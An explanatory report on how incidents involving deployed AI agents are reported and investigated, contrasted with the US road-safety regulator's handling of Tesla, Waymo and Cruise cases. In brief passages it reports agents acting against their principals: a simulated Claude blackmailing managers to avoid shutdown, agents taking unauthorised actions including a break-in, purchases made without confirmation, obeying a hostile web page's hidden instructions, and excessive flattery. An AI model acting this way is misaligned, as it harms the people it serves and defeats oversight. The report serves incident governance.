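# Reporting and investigating incidents involving deployed AI agents

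## What an agent incident is and who has to deal with it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools that act on the world, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. An agent incident is an event in which the agent's actions directly or indirectly cause harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the term in nearly the same sense. Dealing with an incident means learning that an agent has failed, deciding whether to investigate, finding the causes and getting them corrected. Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry have formal systems for this work, which collect reports of near misses as well as accidents. Companies and governments are still building such systems for AI agents.

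### An agent and its parts

Suppose a dental practice uses an agent to order supplies. Each Monday the agent reads the stock list. If gloves are running low, it compares prices on three suppliers' websites, buys more with the practice's card and emails the receipt to the manager. The manager typed only something like "keep us in gloves and masks, and don't overspend", and the agent worked out the steps itself.

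*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from older systems on these points. Unlike a chatbot, which deals only with its user, an agent deals directly with the world, in this case with the suppliers' shops. It can also adapt to vague instructions, whereas conventional software needs exact ones. When something goes wrong, the harm can therefore fall on someone who never used the agent, and there may be no exact instruction against which to judge what it did.

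The core of an agent is the model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. A model cannot click a button or spend money on its own. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model. It assembles the model's input from the standing instructions written by whoever built the agent (the system prompt), the manager's request and the contents of the web page. It then passes the model's output to the tools, which do the clicking and paying. Permissions determine what each tool is allowed to do. A card with a monthly limit of £300 and a card with no limit are the same tool with different permissions. The cybersecurity agencies of five countries also count memory and outside data sources as parts of an agent, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary of their joint guidance.

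Any of these parts can be at fault, but the model often gets blamed for faults in the others. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a programming agent that leaves a bug in place because the scaffold does not show it all the error messages. They also cite an agent that had remote access to its user's computer and altered the system until the machine no longer worked. Narrower permissions would have limited that damage, whatever the model got wrong.

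One more distinction matters to anyone who has to count failures. Two dental practices that subscribe to the same purchasing product run two *instances* of it, in the vocabulary of Chan and colleagues: each has its own history, tools and memory, and the two can behave differently. A bad order at one practice may come from that practice's settings, or from a defect that every customer shares. (The related phrase "agentic AI" usually means something larger. The OECD's article *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* (2026) keeps it for systems in which several agents divide up a task and work on it together.)

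### The people around it

The developer is the organisation that trains the model or builds the agent. These may be two companies, one that trained a general-purpose model and another that built a purchasing product on it. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, in this case the dental practice, and the user is the manager who gives it instructions. An affected third party is a person or organisation that did not choose to use the agent but that the agent acts on, such as the supplier who has to take back a van-load of gloves. The regulator is a public authority that can demand information or require a correction. Which authority this is depends on the country and the kind of harm.

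As Chan and colleagues note, agents are not legal entities, so every duty has to fall on a person or an organisation. They propose technical ways to link an agent's actions to that person or organisation. They also point out that an employee who used the agent may share responsibility with the managers who reviewed its actions and the company that hired the employee.

Knowledge of an incident is scattered in the same way. The supplier sees an odd order, the practice sees the bill, and the developer may hold the only full record of what the agent read and did. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, conclude that no single party can see every sign of harm. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* (2026), participants in a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology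 (NIST) wanted stronger contract terms on who must notify whom.

### Incident, hazard and near miss

The most widely borrowed definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, a circumstance or a run of events in which harm results, directly or indirectly, from the way an AI system was developed or used, or from its malfunction. They list four kinds of harm:

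- injury or harm to people's health, including mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, to communities or to the environment.

A hazard is an event or situation that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have become incidents but did not, and standing dangers that have not yet produced any event. The dental practice's agent is arguably a hazard from the day somebody gives it a card with no spending limit.

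*A wrong purchase.* The manager asks the agent what a case of gloves costs, and the agent orders forty cases. Perset and Aranda count financial loss as harm to property, so this is an incident. A similar case occurred in 2025 with Operator, an agent OpenAI released to the public. A journalist at The Washington Post asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and gave it his address and the logins to his grocery services. In under ten minutes, it bought a dozen without asking him, for $31 including delivery. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, lists the purchase.

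*A wrong purchase cancelled in time.* The agent places the same order, but the manager happens to open the confirmation email and cancels before the supplier charges the card. Nobody loses anything, so this is a near miss or, in the OECD's terms, a hazard. If the supplier keeps a cancellation fee, it becomes a small incident. The agent makes the same mistake whether or not the manager reads her email in time, which is a good reason to collect near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found that definitions of an incident differ on whether to include them. The AI Incident Database includes "near harm" as well as harm. Aviation calls the serious harm an accident and uses "incident" for lesser occurrences that affect or could affect safety, so an aviation incident may be closer to an OECD hazard.

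*A purchase made because of a hostile web page.* One of the suppliers' pages contains hidden text telling any visiting agent to order forty cases, and the agent obeys. This is a prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material the agent reads. The practice has lost the same money, and the OECD definition covers intentional misuse, so this purchase is also an incident. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation for NIST, proposes one category for attacks on AI systems and another for harm from misuse or malfunction. It puts prompt injection in the first, whereas the unprompted glove order would be a malfunction and belong in the second. US guidance of October 2026 covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. The guidance excludes the hostile-page purchase because the agencies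 behind it count an attacker's instructions as instructions.

A manager who receives a delivery that nobody wanted can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or was attacked until someone reads the record of what information the agent had. A definition of an incident based on harm can be applied the day the delivery arrives, while one based on who instructed the agent may have to wait for an investigation. This is a practical argument for letting people report harm first and determining the cause afterwards.

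A drawback of the OECD definition is that it sets no minimum severity, so the egg incident qualifies along with a failure that shuts down a hospital. That suits a public database, but no regulator could investigate every incident that small. Perset and Aranda partly address this by defining a narrower class of *serious* incidents, which includes deaths and serious harm to health or property, and they leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious. They also observe that small incidents can add up to a serious one. If an agent product overspends by $31 for each of a million customers, each customer loses little, but the total is $31 million. According to Sidhu and colleagues, whether that is one incident or a million is an open question.

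### Response, reporting and investigation

Once an agent has done harm there are three jobs to do, and people often confuse them.

Incident response means stopping the damage. The manager blocks the card, cancels what she can and switches the agent off. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an association of AI developers, describes response as the work that internal teams and affected parties do in real time to contain, mitigate and recover from an incident (*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, slides, 2026).

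Reporting an incident means telling someone with responsibility for dealing with it. The FMF uses the term more narrowly, for a formal notice to a government body, within a fixed period, that a qualifying event has occurred. In everyday use, it also covers informal reports, such as the practice's complaint to the developer or a supplier's call to the police. These matter because a developer's own monitoring misses some harms.

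Investigation means finding the causes of an incident, and aviation has the clearest account of what this involves. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) defines a safety investigation as gathering and analysing information, drawing conclusions about causes and contributing factors and, where appropriate, recommending changes. The investigation's sole objective is to prevent future accidents and incidents, without apportioning blame or liability. Courts may still decide who pays, in separate proceedings.

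The three jobs take different amounts of time, and one can interfere with another. In-Q-Tel (2026), a US investment organisation that works with the intelligence agencies, warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong, and advises every deployer to have a plan for containing the system in the meantime. If a practice waits for an explanation before blocking the card, the agent may have bought eighty cases of gloves by then. But if the practice blocks the card and then wipes and reinstalls the agent, it may never find out what went wrong.

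Reporting cannot replace either of the others. The FMF cautions governments against assuming that a duty to report will give anyone the capacity to respond, and against setting deadlines too short for thorough analysis. Its members are among the companies that would have to meet those deadlines, so they have an interest in the second warning, but it is consistent with In-Q-Tel's estimate. A report due within days can describe what happened but will seldom explain why. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), which sets out the OECD's reporting scheme, offers no guidance on preventive or corrective action.

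### The procedure from start to finish

For an incident that reaches a regulator, the whole course looks like this:

1. **Detect.** A person or a monitoring program notices that an agent has caused harm or nearly done so.
2. **Report.** Whoever noticed tells the deployer or the developer, who tells a regulator where the law requires it.
3. **Preserve evidence.** Deployer and developer keep the activity log (the record of the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls, with their times) along with the settings and software versions then in use.
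4. **Evaluate.** The regulator decides whether the event, alone or together with similar ones, deserves an inquiry.
5. **Investigate.** Investigators reconstruct what the agent did and look for causes in its parts, its instructions and its surroundings.
6. **Correct.** The developer or deployer removes the cause or restricts the agent, under an order if need be.
7. **Check.** Someone tests whether the correction works and watches for the failure to return.

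Response begins at the first step and continues alongside the other steps. An update or a reset can destroy evidence, so preserving it often has to begin before anyone has written a report.

The egg purchase went through a shorter version of this process. The journalist told OpenAI, which replied, in a statement that The Washington Post printed, that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company was examining why the agent occasionally failed to ask for confirmation, and was already tightening the requirement. That response is probably enough for a $31 purchase. But the company that built the agent also judged the failure, looked for its cause and chose the remedy. In a more serious case, most people would want someone else to do at least one of those three things.

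### Why the subject became urgent in 2026

In 2024 the OECD still called "AI incident" an emerging term. By 2026 agents were spreading through ordinary work. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) counts roughly 30 cases, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026, in which agents took unauthorised actions. All of them arose in training or evaluation rather than public deployment, but about half reached an outside party. Scientific American reported one of these, the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The TechRadar writer co-founded a security company, and his own higher count of more than 80 cases deserves more caution than the roughly 30 that the developers disclosed.

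On 16 October NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling agents that overstep their limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes this as the first government effort of its kind. (The agencies' document uses the term "super intelligence" because a recent executive order tells US agencies to use it for AI.) The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, though they may also apply to deployers. None of the outsiders on TechRadar's list was training or evaluating an agent when the incidents affected them. In November NIST announced that it would revise its core guidance on incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* (2026) reports a concern raised at the May workshop that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react.

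## How the US road-safety regulator gets from a crash report to a recall

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) already handles every step of a case involving partly or fully self-driving cars, from the first report to checking the correction. Its Office of Defects Investigation, which has about 90 staff, does most of the work.

Under US law, a manufacturer that knows of a safety defect in its vehicles must recall them, which means telling NHTSA, notifying the owners and offering a free repair or other remedy. A defect relates to safety if it creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in a crash. NHTSA looks for defects that companies have overlooked or not admitted and presses for a recall when it finds one, though it seldom has to do so formally. In the year to March 2026, according to NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation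 Quarterly Metrics*, the public sent in 76,304 complaints, manufacturers began 1,008 recalls and the agency opened 38 investigations.

### Where the information comes from

Much of the information comes from the public. Anyone can file a complaint online or by telephone, and staff read the complaints every day. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) encourages people to supply the vehicle's identification number, photographs and repair orders, and to let the agency share the complaint with the manufacturer. Staff look for a pattern in the complaints. No set number is required to open a case, according to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*.

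Manufacturers are the other main source. Every quarter they report how many vehicles of each model they have built, along with warranty claims, property damage claims, customers' complaints, reports from dealers and field staff, and any claim that a possible defect killed or injured someone. NHTSA gets details of the deaths and injuries, but most of the rest arrives as totals for each component. The production figures let analysts work out how common a fault is. *Preliminary Regulatory Evaluation*, an older assessment of proposed changes to recall reporting, found that manufacturers' data had contributed to 150 preliminary evaluations since 2004 but had prompted only 31 of them.

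Staff also follow news reports, lawsuits, police and fire services, foreign recalls and online forums. Employees of manufacturers, suppliers and dealers can report a defect confidentially, and the law forbids their employers from punishing them for it.

### The Standing General Order

For automated driving, these sources were too slow and varied too much from one company to the next, so in 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order requiring named companies to report certain crashes. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and is due to run until April 2028. It covers two kinds of technology. An *automated driving system*, such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A *Level 2* system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and brake but needs a human driver who pays attention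 throughout. The Order also covers prototypes being tested on public roads.

The reporting trigger, the condition that makes a report compulsory, has two parts. The system must have been engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash or during it, and the crash must have had certain results. A company has five calendar days to report a crash in which:

- someone died or went to hospital for treatment;
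- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, a cyclist or another vulnerable road user;
- an air bag deployed;
- a vehicle needed towing away (for automated driving systems only).

Companies must also report less serious crashes of automated driving systems by the 15th of the following month. These are crashes that likely caused more than $1,000 of property damage, and crashes that caused less damage but in which the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck something.

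If a robotaxi backs into a bollard and does $300 of damage, its operator must include the crash in that month's reports. If another car bumps the robotaxi while it is standing still and does the same damage, the operator doesn't have to report it. If a driver using a Level 2 system hits the bollard, the manufacturer has to report the crash only if an air bag goes off or someone goes to the hospital.

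The five days start when the company has *notice*, which NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* defines broadly. A signal from the vehicle, a customer's email, a news story or a lawsuit is enough, even if the company has not verified the information or disputes it. A first report may therefore be incomplete. If the company later receives materially different information on certain points, it must file an update by the 15th of the next month, but it has no duty under the Order to look for more.

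The form covers the vehicle's identity, the place and conditions, what the vehicle hit, how it was moving beforehand, the worst injury alleged, whether air bags deployed, whether police are investigating and what data exist. It also covers whether the vehicle was within its *operational design domain*, the conditions in which its maker designed it to drive itself, and includes a free-text narrative of the crash. NHTSA publishes the reports monthly, without personal details. Companies may ask it to withhold the software version, the answer about the design domain and the narrative as business secrets. An outsider would probably need those three items most to understand why the crash happened.

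A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The 2025 amendment reduced these duties. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) had required companies to report the most serious crashes within one day and to file a monthly report even when they had nothing to report. Every company connected with a crash also had to report it separately. Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes* cited a December 2024 Reuters story that the president-elect's transition team had recommended going further and repealing the Order.

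In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the 2025 version unchanged and announced plans to make it a permanent regulation. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains why it rejected most of the changes commenters proposed. It refused to require reports of near misses because that would add to companies' work. It also declined to have reports independently verified because this would delay them, and it wants reports while the evidence is fresh. The agency expects some 110 companies to file about 9,600 reports and updates a year, each taking roughly two hours.

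NHTSA also refused to collect mileage, so the published counts include no measure of exposure, the amount of activity in which crashes could have occurred. A company with more crashes may simply have driven further. It may also learn of more of its crashes, since some manufacturers receive data from a vehicle almost immediately after a crash, while others hear of one only if the owner contacts them. By late 2024, Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported under the Order. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Reuters, as Engadget noted, that Tesla both had more cars with driver assistance on the road and collected more crash data than its rivals. Those 40 crashes are good reason to investigate Tesla, but they can't show that its system is worse than anyone else's. NHTSA likewise calls the Order an early-warning mechanism, and it can demand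 mileage once it investigates.

### Screening

Staff first discard reports unrelated to vehicle safety, such as complaints about seat upholstery or road surfaces. An investigator groups the remaining reports that seem to share a cause into an "issue", searches for similar vehicles and earlier cases, and scores the issue on a risk matrix. The matrix combines severity, which depends on how badly the fault could hurt someone and whether a driver would notice it in time, with frequency, which has five levels. In NHTSA's general version of the matrix, a potentially fatal fault that gives no warning scores yellow at the lowest frequency and red at every higher one. If the driver would notice the fault in time, it scores green at the two lowest frequencies and reaches red only at the fourth.

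A second score ranks the issue against other waiting issues. Investigators take the leading candidates to a weekly "Hot Issues" meeting of the office's managers, and the office's director decides whether to open an investigation. The director does not have to open one, even if the issue has a red score.

In practice, NHTSA did not consistently assign priority scores to issues, according to *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process for Safety Defect Analysis* (2023), an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general. Of 182 issues under review in September 2021, 74 had no priority score, including some that involved fires and fuel leaks. The auditors selected ten issues with the highest priority scores. More than eight months later, NHTSA was still reviewing five of them, including three with red scores.

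The office also relied heavily on informal talks with manufacturers. In one case it decided against an investigation because it expected the manufacturer to act. Four months later the manufacturer had done nothing and could not remember discussing the problem. NHTSA says regular talks have led to more recalls, and earlier in a vehicle's life. Its recall totals are consistent with that, but unwritten agreements are hard to enforce.

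Members of the public can file a *defect petition* asking NHTSA to open an investigation. The agency must grant or deny the petition within 120 days, but it took 695 days to deny one it received in April 2018.

### Preliminary evaluation and engineering analysis

The office opens a *preliminary evaluation*, the first formal stage, when it thinks it has enough evidence of a possible safety defect. It publishes a short opening document identifying the vehicles and the suspected fault. The investigator then sends the manufacturer an information request letter to obtain technical documents and details of complaints, claims and crashes that may be relevant, and analyses the reply.

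NHTSA can close the evaluation without action if the risk looks small. In one case cited by the inspector general, Jeep and Dodge seat belts were failing to retract. NHTSA closed it because occupants could notice the problem, failures were becoming rarer and nobody had been hurt. More often in the auditors' sample, NHTSA closed the case after the manufacturer began a recall. If the evidence points to a defect but leaves too many questions unanswered, NHTSA moves the case up to an *engineering analysis*.

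In this second stage, investigators can send more letters to the manufacturer and ask its competitors about similar vehicles. They can also inspect vehicles, survey owners and run tests at NHTSA's research centre in Ohio. As before, the case ends when the agency finds too little evidence or the manufacturer takes action that the agency accepts.

If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can convene a panel of its own experts to review the evidence and then send a letter requesting a recall. The agency can then make a formal finding that a defect exists and order a recall, and the Department of Justice can ask a federal court to compel one. According to NHTSA, most defect cases end before any formal finding. The threat of an order gives the manufacturer a reason to settle, in which case it writes the recall report and proposes the remedy itself.

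### The recall and the check on it

A manufacturer must file a recall report within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, about a safety defect. The report describes the defect, the risk, the affected vehicles, how the company discovered the problem and what it will do about it. The company must write to owners within 60 days and then report, for at least six quarters, how many vehicles it has repaired. Owners have no legal duty to bring a car in, so some defective cars stay on the road for years. Over-the-air updates avoid this problem.

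NHTSA can open a *recall query* if there are signs that the remedy does not work or that the recall left out affected vehicles. The query proceeds much like a preliminary evaluation, with the same letters and analysis, and can lead to another recall. For example, NHTSA investigated Ford's large pickup trucks because their power tailgates sometimes opened while the trucks were moving. It closed its preliminary evaluation when Ford recalled the trucks in 2019, and in 2021 it opened a query into whether that recall had fixed the problem.

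### How long it takes

Until 2023 the office aimed to finish a preliminary evaluation or a recall query in 120 days and an engineering analysis in 365. It rarely met either target. The inspector general found that 26 of 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019 had overrun, as had seven of eight in a smaller sample from 2021. The averages below include cases that were still open at the time of the audit, so some of those cases took longer than the times counted here.

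| Investigation | Old target | Average, 2018–19 sample | Average, 2021 sample | Current target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 days | 617 days | 296 days | 8 months |
| Engineering analysis | 365 days | 1,001 days | 307 days (one case) | 18 months |
| Recall query | 120 days | 488 days | none in sample | 8 months |

Staff blamed delays on a large volume of correspondence, slow internal approvals and manufacturers' requests for more time. In April 2021, one manufacturer asked to postpone an answer due that June. Managers agreed the same month but did not tell the investigator, who drafted the paperwork in October.

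NHTSA replied that it may keep an investigation open after a recall to check whether the remedy works, and that it does not wait until closing a case to make a manufacturer act. This is a fair objection to judging the office by closing dates alone, but it does not explain why some high-priority issues had waited more than eight months without an investigation.

The agency has since adopted the longer targets in the table. The preliminary evaluations in the 2021 sample took nearly ten months on average, longer than even the new target allows.

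### Tesla Autopilot

The Autopilot investigation concerned cars that customers owned and drove on public roads. NHTSA first looked at the system in June 2016, after a fatal crash in Florida, and closed that preliminary evaluation in January 2017 without identifying a defect. It opened a second evaluation in August 2021. By then it knew of eleven crashes since 2018 in which Teslas with Autopilot or cruise control engaged had driven into places where emergency crews were working. The crashes had injured 17 people and killed one. The agency also asked twelve other manufacturers about their driver assistance systems.

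In June 2022 it moved the case up to an engineering analysis, which covered about 830,000 cars. Investigators went through 956 reported crashes and set aside about half, because the data were too thin, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was not in use or had nothing to do with the crash. That left 467, which fell into three groups:

- in 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to react to;
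- in 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for instance in the wet;
- in 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering without meaning to.

At least 13 crashes in the investigation had killed someone and involved foreseeable misuse by the driver.

Although no part of these cars had broken, NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, given how much of the driving it took over. Under US law, a driver's inattention does not necessarily excuse the manufacturer. NHTSA's 2023 Order cites a 1975 appeals court decision about General Motors pickup trucks to show that misuse can support a finding of a defect if the manufacturer could have foreseen it.

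On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States, though it said it disagreed with the agency's analysis. The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings and further checks on the driver. The recall came 28 months after the agency opened the second preliminary evaluation.

NHTSA closed the engineering analysis in April 2024 and simultaneously opened a recall query. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and the agency soon cited 20 such cases. It also questioned why owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it. An update can reach two million cars without any garage visits, but a high completion rate is weak evidence that drivers have started watching the road.

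The 467 crashes are an undercount. Tesla's cars send automatic reports mainly when an air bag deploys, which NHTSA estimated happens in only about 18% of police-recorded crashes. The agency could be confident that it had found a pattern, but the missing crashes kept it from calculating a reliable crash rate.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

The Waymo case moved faster, and it began without a crash. In September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi carrying passengers in public service in Atlanta, with no human driver, drove around a school bus stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. It hit nobody, and the Order defines a crash as a physical impact, so Waymo had no duty under it to report the event. NHTSA learned of it from the news and opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2,000 vehicles in October.

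More cases came from the school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras. The district had counted 19 times since the start of the school year that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses. Waymo updated its software in November, but the district reported further violations after the update. In December NHTSA sent the company a detailed information request, and Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. The recall came about two months after the agency opened the case, compared with 28 months for Tesla.

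This case was easier than Autopilot, partly because Waymo runs its own fleet and can change every car at once. The rule about school buses is also clear, and anyone who watches the video can see whether a car broke it. With Autopilot, investigators had to judge what an attentive driver would have done in each crash. The Waymo recall came faster, but it described a fix that the cars already had, and Austin's reports had given reason to doubt that the fix worked.

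After the recall, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent body that investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry in January 2026. In July, Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* (2026) still listed the school bus incidents among the industry's safety problems, along with a newer recall of thousands of Waymo vehicles for driving through construction zones at speed. NHTSA told Stillman that it was developing standards for how automated vehicles behave, with tests to measure them, and that it would continue to handle individual failures through recalls and enforcement.

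Two months earlier, NHTSA had declined to add events like these near misses at school buses to the Order. The agency did not need a report from Waymo about the incidents in Atlanta and Austin, because other people's cameras had recorded them. Probably no one outside the company would have noticed a similar error on an empty road at night.

### Late and incomplete reports

Mandatory crash reporting still depends on the company to comply. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an *audit query*, an inquiry into whether a company has met its reporting duties, because many of Tesla's crash reports had arrived months after the crashes. The Order then in force required most of those reports within either one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it told the agency it had fixed.

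That explanation may be true, but it is a weak defence because an automatic message from a vehicle already counts as notice. NHTSA wanted to know what had caused the delays, how many reports they affected and whether any were still missing. Getting answers may take a long time, since the audit queries in the inspector general's older sample had been open for an average of 1,053 days.

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, reported a crash promptly but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On the night of 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car operating in the company's public service. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

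Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company's one-day report to NHTSA and its report ten days after the crash both described the collision and omitted the dragging. A reader would have concluded that a human driver had caused the accident and that the robotaxi had stopped. The software made its most dangerous error after it stopped, and Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to correct that error.

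Several authorities penalised Cruise. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the state's utilities commission later fined it $112,500. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to accept closer supervision of its reporting. That November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

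The payment to NHTSA was about 1% of the current maximum in the Order. Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise far more than the fines, because it could no longer run driverless cars in its home city. In December 2024, the company was shutting down its robotaxi programme, according to Engadget.

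## Why open-ended actions are harder to investigate than driving

NHTSA's procedure relies on five features of driving. A car does one kind of task, in conditions its maker can describe. A crash is a visible physical event. Traffic law sets out how a vehicle should behave. Every vehicle has a registered maker and owner, and the miles it covers show how much opportunity it had to crash. Most AI agents lack at least some of these features, so an investigator has to work out facts that a road-safety engineer can look up.

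### What the investigator has to do without

A robotaxi operator must tell NHTSA whether a crash happened within the car's operational design domain. The dental practice's purchasing agent has no such domain on record and can open any website its browser can reach. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that an agent's risks depend on its surroundings, its tools and its permissions. One of their examples is a trial in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in the company's office. Claude found suppliers of speciality drinks, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. In a later trial with better models, results in Anthropic's offices improved a good deal, but at The Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

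When NHTSA tests the tailgate of one truck, it learns something about every truck of that model. A finding about an agent in one office may not hold in another where the task is nearly the same but the customers are different. Agents also pick up tools and data as they run, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed in testing (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, *Beyond Predictable Paths*, 2026).

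A crash has a time and a place, whereas an agent incident is a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and uses of memory. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the people involved may not agree on what happened. Sidhu and colleagues list deciding when an incident begins and ends among the field's open problems. For example, if the purchasing agent misreads a stock list in March, stores the wrong figure and orders too much in June, an investigator who starts with the June order may never look at the March list.

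Some of the harm agents cause isn't visible. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on who should be liable for agents, mentions earnings lost with a missed job opportunity. A rejected applicant may not know that an agent sorted the applications, so the harm can be discovered late or never. Developers' monitoring doesn't reliably detect incidents either. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

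Many tasks given to agents have no clear rule like the one about stopped school buses, and no correct answer to compare the agent's action with. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. The EU's AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy from the systems it classes as high-risk, but the technical standard sets no accuracy threshold.

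Without an outside standard, an investigator may have to use the developer's own. The European Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on serious AI incidents treats a system as malfunctioning if it does not perform as intended or falls short of the performance levels in its provider's technical documentation, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025). If a developer promises little in that documentation, its system can meet the documented levels even if it performs poorly.

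An investigator can identify a car's owner from its number plate and its maker from its identification number. A supplier who receives strange orders from an agent may have only an email address. Even if the supplier traces the orders to the dental practice, the investigator must still identify the developers and the companies that run the tools. NHTSA can usually send its main information request to one manufacturer, but an investigator looking into an agent may have to write to all of these companies, and they may not have the same duty to answer. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the makers of third-party tools often fall outside the AI Act's main categories, so information sharing depends largely on contracts.

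Miles driven measure exposure only roughly, because motorways and city streets carry different risks, but they are a common unit. Agents lack one, because a "task" may be one price check or a thousand purchases. In tests, the unit can be a run. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, according to *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review. This is not a failure rate for products in use, because the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. Someone has to choose what to count before calculating a rate for a deployed agent, and a developer would naturally prefer the unit that makes its product look safest.

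### Whether anything failed

If a brake hose bursts, an investigator knows that something failed before asking who is responsible. With an agent, people can agree on every action it took and still disagree about whether any of them was a failure.

Suppose a practice manager gives an agent the vague instruction to "keep us in gloves and masks, and don't overspend". The agent orders from three suppliers at once, keeps whichever delivery comes first and sends the others back under the suppliers' free returns policies. The practice never runs out and never overpays. The agent has followed its instruction and broken no supplier's rules, but a small supplier loses money because it pays for carriage both ways every week.

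Under the OECD's definition this is an incident, because use of the system led to the loss. It is less clear whether the agent malfunctioned, since the manager got what she asked for. Interface asks whether in such cases the user should have written a better instruction or the developer should have built an agent that copes with ambiguous ones. The Autopilot case is a useful comparison because it centered on inattention that Tesla could have foreseen. A developer can foresee vague instructions even more easily, since people buy agents to avoid writing exact ones, so the developer seems to bear most of the responsibility for the first few returns. If the supplier complains and the manager changes nothing, she becomes more responsible for later ones.

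Some limits on an agent are obvious even if nobody writes them down. In another Anthropic experiment, set in a simulated company, Claude had a broad goal such as promoting US industrial competitiveness. It read in the company's emails that managers planned to shut it down, and it threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. No instruction had ruled out blackmail, but no reasonable user would have wanted it, as Gardhouse and colleagues observe. Almost everyone would call this a failure. The case of the returned gloves is harder to judge because reasonable people disagree about whether a buyer may treat a supplier that way.

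An agent running a vending machine can lose money over a month by giving discounts that are each ordinary trade. An investigator who checks each sale separately will find nothing wrong, because the failure is in the total. It is more useful to ask who could have seen the total and set a limit on it. For the vending machine, that was Anthropic, which was both developer and deployer.

Attackers can exploit the same weakness. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) recounts Anthropic's November 2025 report that a state-linked group had used Claude in a real cyberattack by breaking the work into tasks that looked innocent. The attackers were to blame, but whether Anthropic also failed depends on whether it could have connected the tasks in time, which the victims could not judge.

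Harmless parts can also combine to cause a fault while a developer is building a system. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model then in public use, excessively flattering. OpenAI concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial might together have caused the problem. Testing each change separately could not rule out a fault caused by the combination.

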